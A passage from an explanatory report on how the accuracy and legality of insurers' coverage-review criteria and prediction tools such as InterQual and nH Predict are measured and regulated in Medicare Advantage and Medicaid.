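
Someone who says that a rubric is valid, or that it isn't, could be answering any of four questions. Each needs its own evidence.

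| Question | Usual name | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do two reviewers using the rubric reach the same answer? | Reliability | Two people review the same files separately |
| Does the rubric agree with experts? | Criterion validity | Experts judge the same files without seeing the rubric's result |
| Do patients do worse when insurers follow it? | Predictive validity | Researchers follow patients, ideally after random assignment |
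| Does it match the legal standard? | Legal conformity | Reviewers apply Medicare's own rules to the same files |

A rubric that does well on one question may still do badly on another. Two nurses could apply the invented 50-metre rule identically and both send the wrong woman home. A rubric could also be unlawful without harming anyone, for example if it refused Medicare-covered stays to patients who recovered well anyway.

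### Agreement between reviewers

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called *kappa*, which is 0 if two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree.

Doctors relying on their own judgement can agree very little with one another. In the Canadian study *ACSC Indicator*, three internal medicine specialists read the charts of 82 patients admitted to Calgary hospitals for uncomplicated high blood pressure and rated how avoidable each admission was. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.092. One specialist considered 27 of the admissions avoidable, another 22 and the third only 5.

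Results like this are a strong argument for having rubrics at all. In their literature review *Determining appropriateness for rehabilitation or other subacute care*, Poulos and Eagar (2007) explain that utilization review originally relied on the reviewer's judgement. Utilization review's designers turned to explicit criteria after finding that even physicians chosen for their expertise disagreed too often. Two nurses applying a criterion such as "Oxygen ≥ 40%" have much less to disagree about.

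*Measuring appropriate use of acute beds* (2000), a systematic review, found that few review tools had been adequately tested for either reliability or validity. The most widely tested tool was the Appropriateness Evaluation Protocol (AEP), which researchers published in 1981 and which American insurers do not commonly license today.

### Agreement with experts

Kalant, Berlinguet and colleagues (2000), in *How valid are utilization review tools in assessing appropriate use of acute care beds?*, compared InterQual with the judgments of a panel of cardiologists. They studied 75 consecutive patients who entered a Montreal coronary care unit in March 1998 with a suspected heart attack or unstable angina. Trained reviewers applied the 1997 InterQual criteria, the AEP and a tool derived from the AEP to every day of each stay. Three cardiologists who hadn't treated the patients then read day-by-day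 summaries, judged each day independently and met to resolve disagreements.

InterQual did best overall, with a kappa of 0.45 against about 0.25 for each of the others. Kappa doesn't show which way the errors went, though. After the day of admission, InterQual caught 94% of the days that the panel considered unnecessary, but it also failed 43% of the days that the panel considered appropriate. The panel approved of 67% of these days, so 100 of them would divide roughly like this:

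| | Panel: appropriate | Panel: unnecessary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met InterQual criteria | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Failed InterQual criteria | 29 | 31 | 60 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

InterQual and the panel agree on 69 of the 100 days. Chance would produce agreement on about 47, given how often each approved a day. Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which gives (69 − 47) / (100 − 47), or about 0.42. A patient would probably care more about the 60 days that failed the criteria. The cardiologists thought hospital care was appropriate on nearly half of them.

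The AEP erred in the opposite direction. It rejected only 8% of the appropriate days but missed 71% of the unnecessary ones. An insurer that pays by the day has a reason to prefer InterQual's balance of errors, and a patient has a reason to prefer the AEP's. Choosing between the tools therefore partly means deciding which mistake is worse, and a single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

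InterQual's publisher could fairly object that the study tested only the first screen, since in practice a physician can approve a hospital day that fails the criteria. Kalant and colleagues accepted that a second review might help, but doubted that one physician would be enough. Before the cardiologists met, pairs of them had agreed at a kappa of only 0.32, so a lone reviewer would bring back the inconsistency that the criteria were meant to remove. Kalant and colleagues expected a panel to do better, because panels agree with each other much more than individual doctors do.

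That study is 26 years old and covers one ward of one hospital. Two later studies compared InterQual with hospitals' actual decisions, which is a weaker test because hospitals make mistakes too. Wang, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of interqual criteria in determining the need for observation versus hospitalization*, reviewed 503 emergency patients with chronic heart failure from 2009 and 2010. Doctors had admitted 381 and kept 122 for observation, a status for short hospital stays that Medicare treats as outpatient care. Only one variable in InterQual's criteria, a blood test of kidney function, differed significantly between the two groups.

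In *The Accuracy of InterQual Criteria in Determining the Observation Versus Inpatient Status*, Chang, Hollander and colleagues (2020) used a much larger sample of 2,361 people aged 60 or over who had fainted or nearly fainted. All had gone to one of 11 American teaching hospitals between 2013 and 2016. Of the patients who met the 2018 criteria for inpatient care, 51% stayed for more than two midnights, compared with 42% of those who didn't meet them. The criteria therefore only weakly predicted longer stays, and the researchers found no evidence that they had improved since the 2009 edition.

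This probably understates how well InterQual works across all patients who faint. The researchers left out 376 people whose emergency tests had revealed a serious cause, and those are likely the easiest to classify.

The two-midnight comparison comes from a 2014 Medicare payment rule, so the study also partly tests whether the criteria match a legal standard. The classification matters for care after discharge because time under observation doesn't count towards the three inpatient days that traditional Medicare requires before a nursing facility stay.

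All three accuracy studies concern InterQual. Poulos and Eagar found only limited peer-reviewed information on the proprietary tools, including the Milliman guidelines that became MCG's. InterQual had the most, with about 25 papers or citations, but many of those used the criteria to measure waste and didn't test them. In one Canadian study of 13,242 patients, for example, InterQual classed only 27.5% of hospital days after admission as needing acute care. That result could reflect a huge amount of waste or a strict rubric, depending on whether the criteria are valid, which the researchers assumed.

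### What happens to patients

A rubric could be right even when experts disagree with it. Perhaps the Montreal cardiologists kept people in hospital too long out of habit. A trial could test this by comparing patients who leave when the criteria allow it with similar patients who leave when their doctors think best. Kalant and colleagues knew of no such trial in 2000. Seven years later, Poulos and Eagar still called it "only an assumption" that patients who fail acute care criteria are better off somewhere less intensive. They also found little evidence to guide the choice of patients for rehabilitation, a choice insurers now make using post-acute criteria.

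Chang and colleagues describe an earlier, small study of patients with bleeding in the digestive tract that gives some cause for concern. More than half of the patients who would have been sent home under the criteria later needed further care or had a serious complication. These events ranged from extra intravenous fluid to death, so it's hard to say how many of these patients would have been in real danger at home.

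Research on prior authorization in general is more recent, but it doesn't test whether a particular rubric is valid. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited a new systematic review that associates prior authorization delays with "measurable patient harm". MACPAC cites studies on both sides, including some in which prior authorization cut costs without reducing quality. Delay can hurt patients even if the rubric is perfect. People who appealed a nursing facility denial waited around six days for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*.

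Insurers point to better overall results for their members. Connole (2026), in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*, reports figures from AHIP, the insurers' trade association, that compare Medicare Advantage members with similar people in traditional Medicare. The members had 40% fewer hospital admissions and 30% fewer inpatient days, which could come from better care, refusals to pay for care, or both. The figures also include "126 percent fewer" readmissions, which is impossible because 100% fewer would already mean none.

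### Checking denials against Medicare's rules

The most direct evidence on legal conformity comes from the HHS inspector general's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Reviewers read the case files for a sample of denied requests and found that 13% had met Medicare's coverage rules. In some cases the insurer had said the documentation was insufficient, but the reviewers found that the records already on file were enough. Among denied payment requests for care already provided, 18% met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's billing rules. Human error, such as overlooking a document, caused many of those denials.

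This is a much better design than counting appeals because the reviewers could examine denials that nobody had challenged, and they judged them by Medicare's rules rather than the insurer's rubric. But the 13% covers many kinds of service and includes denials caused by ordinary carelessness, so it can't be attributed to vendors' criteria. It also predates the 2024 limits on internal coverage criteria. A review of denials also can't measure how often insurers approve care that Medicare wouldn't cover.

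### How much can appeals show?

HHS OIG's two June 2026 reports have much larger numbers but no case-file review. They cover requests that 19 Medicare Advantage organisations and their contractors processed in June 2024. These organisations had 86% of all Medicare Advantage enrollees. *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (MedPage Today, 2026) gives the counts for skilled nursing facilities. The organisations denied about 13,500 of 109,400 requests (12%). Patients and providers appealed 2,445 of those denials (18%), and the insurers reversed 2,313 of the appealed denials (95%).

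Denial rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%, but both extremes come from small numbers of requests. The organisation with the lowest rate denied one of 242 requests, and Molina, which had the highest rate, had 591 requests. Among the large insurers, UnitedHealth denied 12.9% of 41,486 requests and Humana denied 13.5% of 26,450.

naviHealth processed half of all the nursing facility requests and denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, HHS OIG found, insurers reversed 97%. Differences between patients might explain some of the gap in denial rates. Across all the organisations, nursing home residents who asked for skilled care got a denial 40% of the time, against 11% for everyone else, so a contractor with many such residents would look strict. That can't be the whole explanation, because the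 July Senate letter notes that naviHealth's denial rate for nursing home residents was itself nearly 50% higher than other insurers'.

The contractor naviHealth denied requests for costlier care settings at higher rates than the overall figures. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that it denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation facilities, compared with 65% and 54% across all 19 organisations.

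#### The bounds

It's tempting to read the 95% as the share of denials that were wrong. The data allow a far wider range. Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and r the share of those appeals that succeed. If every patient had appealed, the share of denials reversed would lie between these limits:

- Lowest: a × r, if insurers reversed none of the denials that patients in fact left alone
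- Highest: a × r + (1 − a), if insurers reversed all of them

For nursing facilities, a is 0.18 and r is 0.95. The lower limit is 0.18 × 0.95, or 17.1%. Adding the 82% of denials that nobody appealed gives an upper limit of 99.1%. The table repeats the calculation for the other two settings, using appeal rates from KFF.

| Setting | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Lowest share reversed | Highest share reversed |
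|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Rehabilitation facility | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |

The lower limit, which is the share of denials that insurers are known to have reversed, is only about four percentage points higher for nursing facility denials. Their overturn rate on appeal was 95%, compared with 36%, but fewer patients appealed them.

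The width of each range is 1 − a, which depends only on how many people appeal. Even if patients had won every nursing facility appeal, the range would still be 82 points wide. More precise overturn rates would barely narrow it, but reviewing a random sample of the denials nobody appealed would narrow it a great deal.

#### What a reversal means

The truth is probably well inside those limits, because the people who appeal aren't a random group. A family with a strong case and a hospital willing to help is more likely to try. Appealed denials would then be wrong more often than average, and the 95% would be an overestimate. But Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole that older people with cognitive decline may be especially badly placed to appeal, so some of the strongest cases may be among the 82% that weren't appealed.

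A reversal doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong, either. AHIP objects that providers often send missing information only on appeal, in which case the reviewer may have been right to deny the request based on the original file. It adds that the reports don't separate medical denials from administrative ones, such as those for facilities outside the plan's network. Both points are reasonable and apply to the denial rates too. Still, missing paperwork can't justify every denial, since HHS OIG's 2022 reviewers found that some of the files insurers had called incomplete had enough information.

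Insurers also have reasons to concede appeals. KFF points out that losing before the independent reviewer would hurt the plan's star rating, the quality score that CMS publishes. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore find it cheaper to concede them all.

UnitedHealth received 42% of the nursing facility appeals, roughly 1,027, and reversed the denial in 99.7% of them, all but about three. It looks like either nearly all the appealed denials were wrong, or the company pays for anyone who appeals, regardless of merit. In the second case, the denial mainly separates patients who appeal from those who don't. UnitedHealth isn't the only reason for the high average, since the other insurers reversed about 91%.

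For the other settings, overturn rates vary so much that they seem to reflect each insurer's approach to appeals as much as the quality of its first decisions. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* gives rates for rehabilitation ranging from 14% at Humana to 86% at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan. Humana might make better initial decisions, or it might be less willing to reverse them. Yaver suggests making insurers give a reason for every reversal, which would distinguish reversals based on new evidence from those that correct mistakes.

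### The "90% error rate"

The complaint in *Lokken* alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. That figure has all the problems described above, as well as others specific to it.

The overturn rate measures errors among appealed denials, not among all decisions. Suppose naviHealth makes 1,000 decisions about whether to continue coverage. It ends coverage in 100 cases, 10 patients appeal, and 9 win. The overturn rate is 90%, but the known mistakes are only 0.9% of all decisions. If every unappealed denial was also wrong, the total rises to 9.9%. A process with a 90% overturn rate could therefore be fairly accurate overall and still seriously harm the people whose coverage it wrongly ends.

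Another is that nH Predict forecasts days, so its errors should be measured in days. The 18-day forecast for the ten invented patients in the earlier example was off by seven days on average. It was exactly right for only one of them, so it too had a 90% error rate if only exact forecasts count as correct, but no single number could have been exactly right for more than one patient. A consistent bias, such as forecasts that are usually shorter than the stays patients need, would count against a model.

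A wrong denial could also come from the coordinators who choose whom to refer or the physicians who sign the decision, rather than from the forecast. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, overlooks this when it treats naviHealth's 97% overturn rate as evidence of how often "their algorithm or AI tools get the decision wrong". High overturn rates are normal in Medicare Advantage. The Medicare Rights Center cites a KFF finding that 82% of appeals against prior authorization denials succeeded across all services, most of which do not involve nH Predict.

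The 97% also comes from requests for admission, whereas *Lokken* is about ending coverage for patients already in a facility. The July Senate letter asks UnitedHealthcare for the missing figures, including how many notices ending coverage it issued, how long patients had stayed by then, how many appealed and won, and how soon those who won received another notice. Even these figures would reflect the whole process, not the model alone.

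None of this shows that nH Predict is accurate. The public has no measurement of its errors at all, in either direction.

### UnitedHealthcare's rising denials

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for prior authorization of post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. It also found that the denial rate for nursing facilities in 2022 was nine times the 2019 rate. The July letter gives the 2022 nursing facility rate as 12.6%, which implies a 2019 rate of about 1.4%.

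naviHealth took over this work in 2021, which makes it a natural suspect. But the company was also testing its sorting model and adopting the software that highlights evidence for reviewers. The Subcommittee called the data troubling whether they resulted from "predictive technology or human discretion", and it didn't claim to know which.

There are good reasons not to attribute these denials to nH Predict in particular. The denials concern admission, while the main allegation against the model concerns how long patients stay. The combined rate also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals, where naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations has sworn that the company doesn't use the model. If she is right, naviHealth's highest denial rates in June 2024 were in the two settings without nH Predict, and something else must explain them. Possible explanations include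 Medicare's stricter conditions for rehabilitation, naviHealth's reading of those conditions and pressure to save money.

According to the same sworn statement, in May 2023 naviHealth stopped running an nH Predict report when it referred nursing facility requests to a medical director. If those reports had been causing many denials, the denial rate should have fallen. It was 12.9% in June 2024, slightly above the 12.6% of 2022. This is only weak evidence in the model's favour, because other things changed in those two years and staff may have kept making decisions the way they had learned to.

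At 41,486 requests a month, that rise of 0.3 percentage points means about 1,500 extra denials a year, not the "thousands" the letter describes. The much larger increase before 2022 is what needs explaining.

### Past denials as an answer key

These trends can't show whether automated tools make review more accurate, as insurers claim, or worse, as critics claim. Comparing the rate of wrongful denials with and without automation would be better evidence, but outsiders would struggle to make that comparison. In Medicaid, MACPAC found that the federal government and the states have limited visibility into how insurers' use of automation affects access to care.

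Companies often test their tools against their own earlier decisions. Suppose an insurer denied 120 of 1,000 old requests, including 20 it should have approved. A model that copies every past decision scores 100%, while a better model that approves those 20 but otherwise copies them scores 98%. The insurer would probably pick the first.

When CVS tested its hospital admissions model, it counted the approvals it disagreed with as "Mistake" approvals. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that these were ten times as common for post-acute care as for acute hospital care. The model may have wrongly approved many post-acute requests. But if CVS had been denying too many of them, a model more accurate than CVS's reviews would have produced the same result.

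Correcting the old data with the results of appeals would fix only part of the problem, because the insurer would relabel only the denials that patients had overturned. A model trained on those labels could learn to deny the kinds of patients who don't appeal.

A company could also produce that pattern deliberately. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. Such predictions could help an insurer catch mistakes early, but they could equally let it approve requests from people likely to appeal and keep denying everyone else's. Its overturn rate would fall in both cases, so regulators who reward a low overturn rate could end up rewarding selective denials. The Subcommittee's findings don't show that UnitedHealthcare used predictions this way.

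### A study that could settle it

A useful study would start with an audit in which panels of three clinicians review random samples of approvals, appealed denials and unappealed denials. The panels would apply Medicare's rules to each file as it stood on the day of the decision, without knowing the insurer's decision or the rubric's recommendation. A second set of panels would review some of the same cases to measure how consistently the experts judge them.

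A sample of 400 unappealed nursing facility denials would be enough for the panels to estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points. That would shrink the 82-point range to about 8 points. HHS OIG already plans an in-depth review of a sample of post-acute case files, which could do much of this for admissions.

An audit still couldn't show whether the rubric caused the errors or whether the errors harmed patients. That would take a trial. For nH Predict, naviHealth could randomly assign teams of coordinators either to work with the forecasts as they do now or to follow a fixed review schedule without seeing them. Assigning teams would work better than assigning individual patients, because a coordinator who sees forecasts for half her patients will start to guess them for the other half. Medical directors would decide cases from both groups without seeing any forecast.

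Researchers would then compare the number of days covered and the share of denials that the panels judged wrong. They would also follow patients for 90 days to count falls, deaths, returns to hospital and how many patients could live at home. If 20% of patients normally return to hospital, detecting a rise to 22% would take about 6,500 patients in each group, and somewhat more because patients of the same team tend to have similar results. UnitedHealth receives more than 41,000 nursing facility requests in a month, so there would be enough patients.

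If a trial showed that the forecasts shortened stays and patients did just as well, the company would have good evidence that it was cutting wasted days. If stays shortened but more patients returned to hospital, the plaintiffs' central concern would be justified, even if a physician had signed every denial. The trial could also show that the forecasts made no difference, which would support neither side's case.

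Researchers could learn something about written guidelines without a trial. Under a rule like the invented one, a patient who walks 48 metres and one who walks 52 are almost alike, except that the first gets approval at once. Comparing outcomes for many patients just on either side of the cut-off would show whether the stay helps people near it. The researchers would need to know the vendor's cut-offs, which are confidential under the licences. They would also have to check that therapists who knew the rule weren't writing down 49 metres for patients they wanted to get in.

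## What does the law require of criteria written by outsiders?

To compare patients on either side of a cut-off, a researcher would first have to find out where it is. A federal rule should make that possible for Medicare Advantage patients, even when a vendor treats the cut-off as a trade secret.

American law regulates coverage criteria in four ways. *Authority* rules limit when an insurer may go beyond the government's criteria. *Publicity* rules require the insurer to publish the criteria it uses. Rules on *individual judgement* require someone to consider the particular patient, and *authorship* rules restrict who may write the criteria. Nearly all of these duties fall on insurers, so they affect vendors mostly through their customers.

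### Authority: when may an insurer add to Medicare's criteria?

Since January 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer may create internal coverage criteria only "when coverage criteria are not fully established" in Medicare's statutes, regulations and coverage determinations. A coverage determination is a ruling on a particular service, which CMS makes for the whole country or a Medicare contractor makes for its region. According to eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, the government's online text of the regulations, an insurer may add criteria in three circumstances:

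- Medicare's provisions are so general that reviewers need more criteria to judge medical necessity consistently.
- A coverage determination explicitly allows coverage beyond the uses it lists.
- Medicare has no applicable criteria at all.

The regulation names Medicare's skilled nursing requirements among the rules that insurers must follow, so an insurer that wants to add its own criteria must argue that those requirements are too general. This is easy to argue, because two nurses can disagree about whether a facility is the only practical place for a patient to get daily therapy, and the insurer could propose something like the invented 50-metre rule to resolve the disagreement. But if every general phrase justifies extra criteria, the regulation does little to limit them.

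Under the regulation, an insurer that supplements a general provision must demonstrate that its criteria have clinical benefits "highly likely to outweigh any clinical harms", including harms from delayed or reduced access to care. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to insurers, gives an example. An insurer might refuse MRI scans with a gadolinium-based dye to patients who have reacted badly to it, unless they first get treatment to prevent another reaction. The benefit is fewer reactions, some of which would be life-threatening, and the harm is missed or late diagnoses. CMS expects the insurer to weigh how common and how serious each is, and to apply the requirement only to patients with a history of such reactions.

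CMS added that an insurer can't assume that coverage criteria in general do more good than harm. In its defence of MCG, Conifer Health closely echoes the regulation's phrase about benefits and harms, and seems to make that assumption.

The evidence standard is a bigger obstacle for vendors. Internal criteria must rest on widely used treatment guidelines or on clinical literature. The guidelines must come from "organizations representing clinical medical specialties", which Optum and MCG are not. The literature must be large randomised trials, large studies that follow patients forward in time, or large reviews of the research. An insurer can still license InterQual or MCG, but only the guidelines and studies behind a criterion can justify using it. Without them, CMS forbids the insurer to adopt the criterion, even where Medicare has no rule of its own.

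Read literally, this requirement would disqualify much of what vendors write. InterQual's frailty criteria, for example, rest partly on the views of outside doctors and customers. Hardly any numerical cut-offs would survive if CMS demanded a trial for each one, so the agency presumably tolerates some judgement in turning evidence into rules. It hasn't said how much, and vendors make most of their value choices when they exercise that judgement.

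In Optum's webinar *Simplifying Medicare compliance*, one of the company's directors told insurers that CMS had cited InterQual in the final rule as appropriate criteria to adopt. The regulation itself names no vendor's product. The memo also makes a general exemption for InterQual hard to believe. If an insurer borrows a coverage determination that a Medicare contractor wrote for another region, CMS treats that determination as the insurer's own internal criteria and applies all the usual tests. It would be odd to hold a private company's criteria to a lower standard than those of Medicare's own contractors.

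Vendors also have a role where Medicare's criteria are complete. Optum's Medicare Navigator puts national and local coverage determinations into InterQual's question-and-answer format. Optum says that one large insurer in the north-east cut its time per review by 20% this way and sent fewer cases to medical directors. Nurses who can see exactly what Medicare requires probably make fewer mistakes. But someone at Optum has to decide how to turn Medicare's prose into questions. If a question is slightly narrower than the original text, it adds a criterion that Medicare never adopted, and the insurer may break the rule without noticing.

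CMS has kept the 2024 limits but has not strengthened them. The wording above was still in force in July 2026, after four rounds of amendments to its section. CMS had proposed to define internal coverage criteria more clearly. According to the American Society of Hematology, which represents blood specialists, the proposal would also have made explicit that insurers can't use such criteria to deny medically necessary care that traditional Medicare covers. AHA (2025) reported that CMS deferred these provisions in its April 2025 final rule. CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) describes the next annual rule mainly as a set of changes to quality ratings and enrolment.

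More changes may come. *CMS issues Medicare Advantage proposals aimed at boosting competition* (Minemyer, 2026) reported a new set of proposals on November 20. *CMS proposes Medicare Advantage food and coverage changes* (2026) gives timelines from 2028 to 2030, so insurers will probably work under the present wording through 2027.

### Publicity: who can read the criteria?

A Medicare Advantage insurer must publish its internal criteria with a summary of the evidence, a list of sources and its reasons for adopting the criteria. CMS explained in the memo that anyone must be able to read the criteria on a website without a subscription or paywall. The criteria can be on a vendor's site if the insurer's own site links to them, and the vendor may first ask visitors for "one or two pieces of basic information".

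Vendors sell portals for this purpose. Optum says its InterQual Transparency tool can show the criteria, their notes and evidence, and any policies the insurer wrote itself. The insurer has "complete control" over what visitors see, so it could publish everything or as little as it thinks CMS will accept.

A read-only portal like Hoag's probably comes close to what CMS allows, but readers who can't copy or print the text would struggle to compare two editions, or one insurer's version with another's. The people most likely to try are researchers, whom CMS wants to have access. The agency also worried that when insurers hire several vendors and post a link to each, patients have to work out which site has the rule for their case.

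CMS told insurers that they can't just refer to third-party criteria, so a link isn't enough. They have to describe and cite the research or specialty guidelines directly. This may be the most useful requirement in the memo for anyone disputing a vendor's rule, because it means an insurer can't offer the vendor's reputation as the evidence.

CMS's *Response to comments (60-day)* records that a few commenters said insurers were still making criteria hard to find and asked for stricter publication rules. CMS replied that such requests were outside the scope of that data collection. The complaints don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that the duty to publish criteria needs more enforcement than it gets.

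The publication duty suits written guidelines much better than predictive models. CMS holds that insurers can't use predictive software to apply internal criteria they haven't published, so an insurer can't lawfully hide an 18-day limit inside a forecast. But if the insurer maintains that the forecast is only a planning tool, it has no criterion to publish and the model stays private. In *Lokken*, the court let UnitedHealth withhold nH Predict's rules and code even from the plaintiffs.

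MCG's "conventions", the agreed interpretations that guide its language model, are a borderline case. They can affect who gets care, so an insurer using them for Medicare Advantage members should arguably publish them with the guideline.

Medicaid has weaker rules. Insurers that manage Medicaid benefits must provide their medical necessity criteria on request, but no federal rule makes them tell states whether they use automation. Patient advocates told MACPAC that insurers and review companies often cited intellectual property protections when refusing to let them examine automated tools. Vendors have a legitimate interest in keeping competitors from copying their software, but that is a poor reason to refuse a confidential inspection by a regulator or an independent expert.

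#### The 2024 prior authorization rule

CMS finalised a separate rule on prior authorization in 2024. It now requires Medicare Advantage insurers, Medicaid programmes and plans on the federal insurance marketplace to post a list of the services that need approval, along with statistics on approvals, denials and response times, but it doesn't require them to post the criteria. They must also give providers a specific reason for each denial, and since January 2026 Medicare Advantage insurers have had seven days instead of 14 to answer a standard request.

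The AMA, the main American doctors' association, examined how insurers were complying under 15 Medicare Advantage contracts. One insurer had posted 832 pages of billing codes without plain-language descriptions. Another published numbers that didn't add up and warned that its data should "not be relied upon". Some insurers left out whole categories of care, including post-acute services. The AMA campaigns against prior authorization and looked at few contracts, but the list of billing codes is hard to defend regardless.

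CMS responded in 2026 with new guidance, *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting*. An insurer doesn't comply if it posts its figures only behind a password or lists codes without descriptions. If its median response time is less than a day, it must report that time in hours, not as "0 days". The AMA welcomed the changes but wants CMS to define prior authorization by how the process works, so that an insurer can't avoid the rule by renaming the process "advance notice" or delegating it to a vendor.

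KFF found from the published figures that insurers denied at least one in eight standard requests in 2025 across the three markets it studied, with wide variation between insurers. A patient could use such figures to avoid an insurer that denies requests unusually often, but she couldn't tell from them whether a strict guideline, a low threshold for review or missing paperwork caused the denials.

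Another part of the rule may help doctors more. From 2027, insurers must let providers' software query their approval requirements directly. Optum describes the aim as bringing the insurer's documentation and decision rules closer to the point of care. A doctor could then learn the insurer's requirements while ordering the service rather than after a denial. CMS (2026) has proposed extending many of the 2024 requirements to prescription drugs.

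### Individual judgement: must a person consider the patient?

A Medicare Advantage insurer must consider the patient's medical history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes when it judges medical necessity. In February 2024, three months after the first *Lokken* complaint, CMS applied this rule to length-of-stay forecasts like nH Predict's. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end her coverage because of that prediction alone. Before it issues a termination notice, someone must reassess her condition and find that she no longer meets the requirements for that level of care. If she uses the fast-track appeal, the insurer must prove that ending coverage was correct.

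So the insurer can't end coverage for the woman with the broken hip on day 18 merely because the model forecast 18 days. Coordinators and physicians comply with the memo if they work the way UnitedHealth describes, but not if they treat forecasts as binding, as the plaintiffs allege. The word "alone" still permits much of the influence a forecast can have. An insurer could use the forecast to choose the review date or decide which cases coordinators should look at most closely, provided that somebody then assesses the patient.

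CMS also wrote that an algorithm doesn't comply if it determines coverage from a larger data set *instead of* the individual's own records. This restricts forecasts far more than it restricts written guidelines. Under the invented rule, the nurse checks Mrs Brown's own file and finds that she walked 52 metres. The 50-metre threshold may be based on data from thousands of other people, but the nurse is still applying it to facts about Mrs Brown. A rule can therefore meet this requirement easily and still be wrong for the patient.

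The memo limits software to ensuring "fidelity with the posted internal coverage criteria", and CMS added that insurers can't use AI to shift the criteria over time. This should rule out a model that becomes stricter as an insurer retrains it on its own denials, but not a published criterion that was too strict from the start. CMS proposed further limits on AI in Medicare Advantage, including some on bias and discrimination, but declined to adopt them in April 2025, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

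#### State laws

MACPAC counted seven states with laws on automation in prior authorization by December 2025. Indiana's law requires insurers to publish their approval requirements and statistics. The laws in the table all require a human to review denials, but they differ in how they define automation and in whether outsiders can audit the tools.

| State | Covers if-then rules as well as AI | Tools open to audit on request |
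|---|---|---|
| Arizona | No | No |
| California | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois | Yes | No |
| Maryland | No | Yes |
| Nebraska | No | Yes |
| Texas | Yes | Yes |

The total had grown to at least ten by late April 2026, counting the laws in Alabama, Utah and Washington that KFF also describes. In Alabama, insurers that use AI must base their decisions on the patient's clinical history and circumstances. Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to the public, regulators, doctors and members, and Washington requires them to apply AI tools fairly.

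Whether a state's law covers vendors' guidelines depends largely on how it defines automation. Software that runs an InterQual decision tree is a set of if-then rules, so the laws of California, Illinois and Texas probably cover it, while those of Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska may not. MACPAC's interviewees disagreed about how broad the definition should be. Some warned that a loose definition could lead states to overregulate simple tools. Advocates for patients and providers wanted a broad one because a fixed rule can also deny people care they need. One advocate had found a coding error in a state's algorithm that led to denials for many people.

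Human review protects patients from some mistakes in the software, but much less from mistakes in the criteria. Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make any denial on medical grounds. A doctor who denies care by following a licensed guideline with a bad cut-off still meets that requirement.

A model bulletin from the state insurance regulators' association, NAIC, deals more directly with the vendor's work. At least 25 states have issued guidance based on it. Under the bulletin, regulators can ask about AI systems that insurers get from third parties, including how the vendor developed, validated and tested them. A regulator could ask naviHealth's customers, for example, whether anyone had compared its forecasts with the stays that patients needed.

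State laws also don't apply to many patients' plans. Federal law overrides state standards for Medicare Advantage plans, which is why five of the seven claims in *Lokken* failed. A federal law on employee benefits exempts plans from most state insurance rules when employers pay workers' medical claims themselves, and KFF notes that most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. These workers have a federal right to a "full and fair" review of their claims, but the government hasn't explained what that means when an insurer uses AI. The Department of Labor brought a case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk without evaluating each one. The case, which may not have involved AI, ended in a settlement that set up a fund for affected members.

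#### The Medicaid commission's recommendations

MACPAC wants federal Medicaid rules to be as clear as Medicare's. The current regulation requires "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any denial in managed care, where private insurers run the benefits. In June 2026 the commission recommended guidance confirming that automated tools can't deny care by themselves and that every denial must reflect the patient's own needs. It also recommended a new regulation requiring expert review in fee-for-service Medicaid, where the state pays providers directly and no equivalent federal rule exists.

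Its other two recommendations are that CMS explain how states can use existing audits and annual reports to monitor automation, and that states write disclosure requirements into their contracts with insurers. The Congressional Budget Office expected none of the four recommendations to affect direct federal spending on Medicaid.

These are modest proposals, and most of the insurers and states interviewed said they already had people review denials. The commission did not examine the use of automation to define clinical criteria, and none of its recommendations restricts who may write those criteria. A state that adopted every recommendation would learn more about the software its insurers use, but a vendor could keep supplying the same criteria.

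### Authorship: who may write the criteria?

Medicare requires insurers to base their criteria on evidence from specialty associations or on good research. For mental health and addiction care, California goes further, requiring many insurers to use the associations' own criteria. The California law, SB 855, passed in 2020, a year after a federal judge found that a large insurer's guidelines were too strict and that cost had influenced them.

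That case, *Wit v. United Behavioral Health*, was a class action against a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages mental health and addiction benefits. The company wrote its own guidelines for deciding whether a patient needed, for example, residential treatment. After a trial, Judge Joseph Spero found in March 2019 that the guidelines were more restrictive than generally accepted standards of care. They put too much weight on getting patients through an immediate crisis and too little on treating the underlying illness, which was often chronic.

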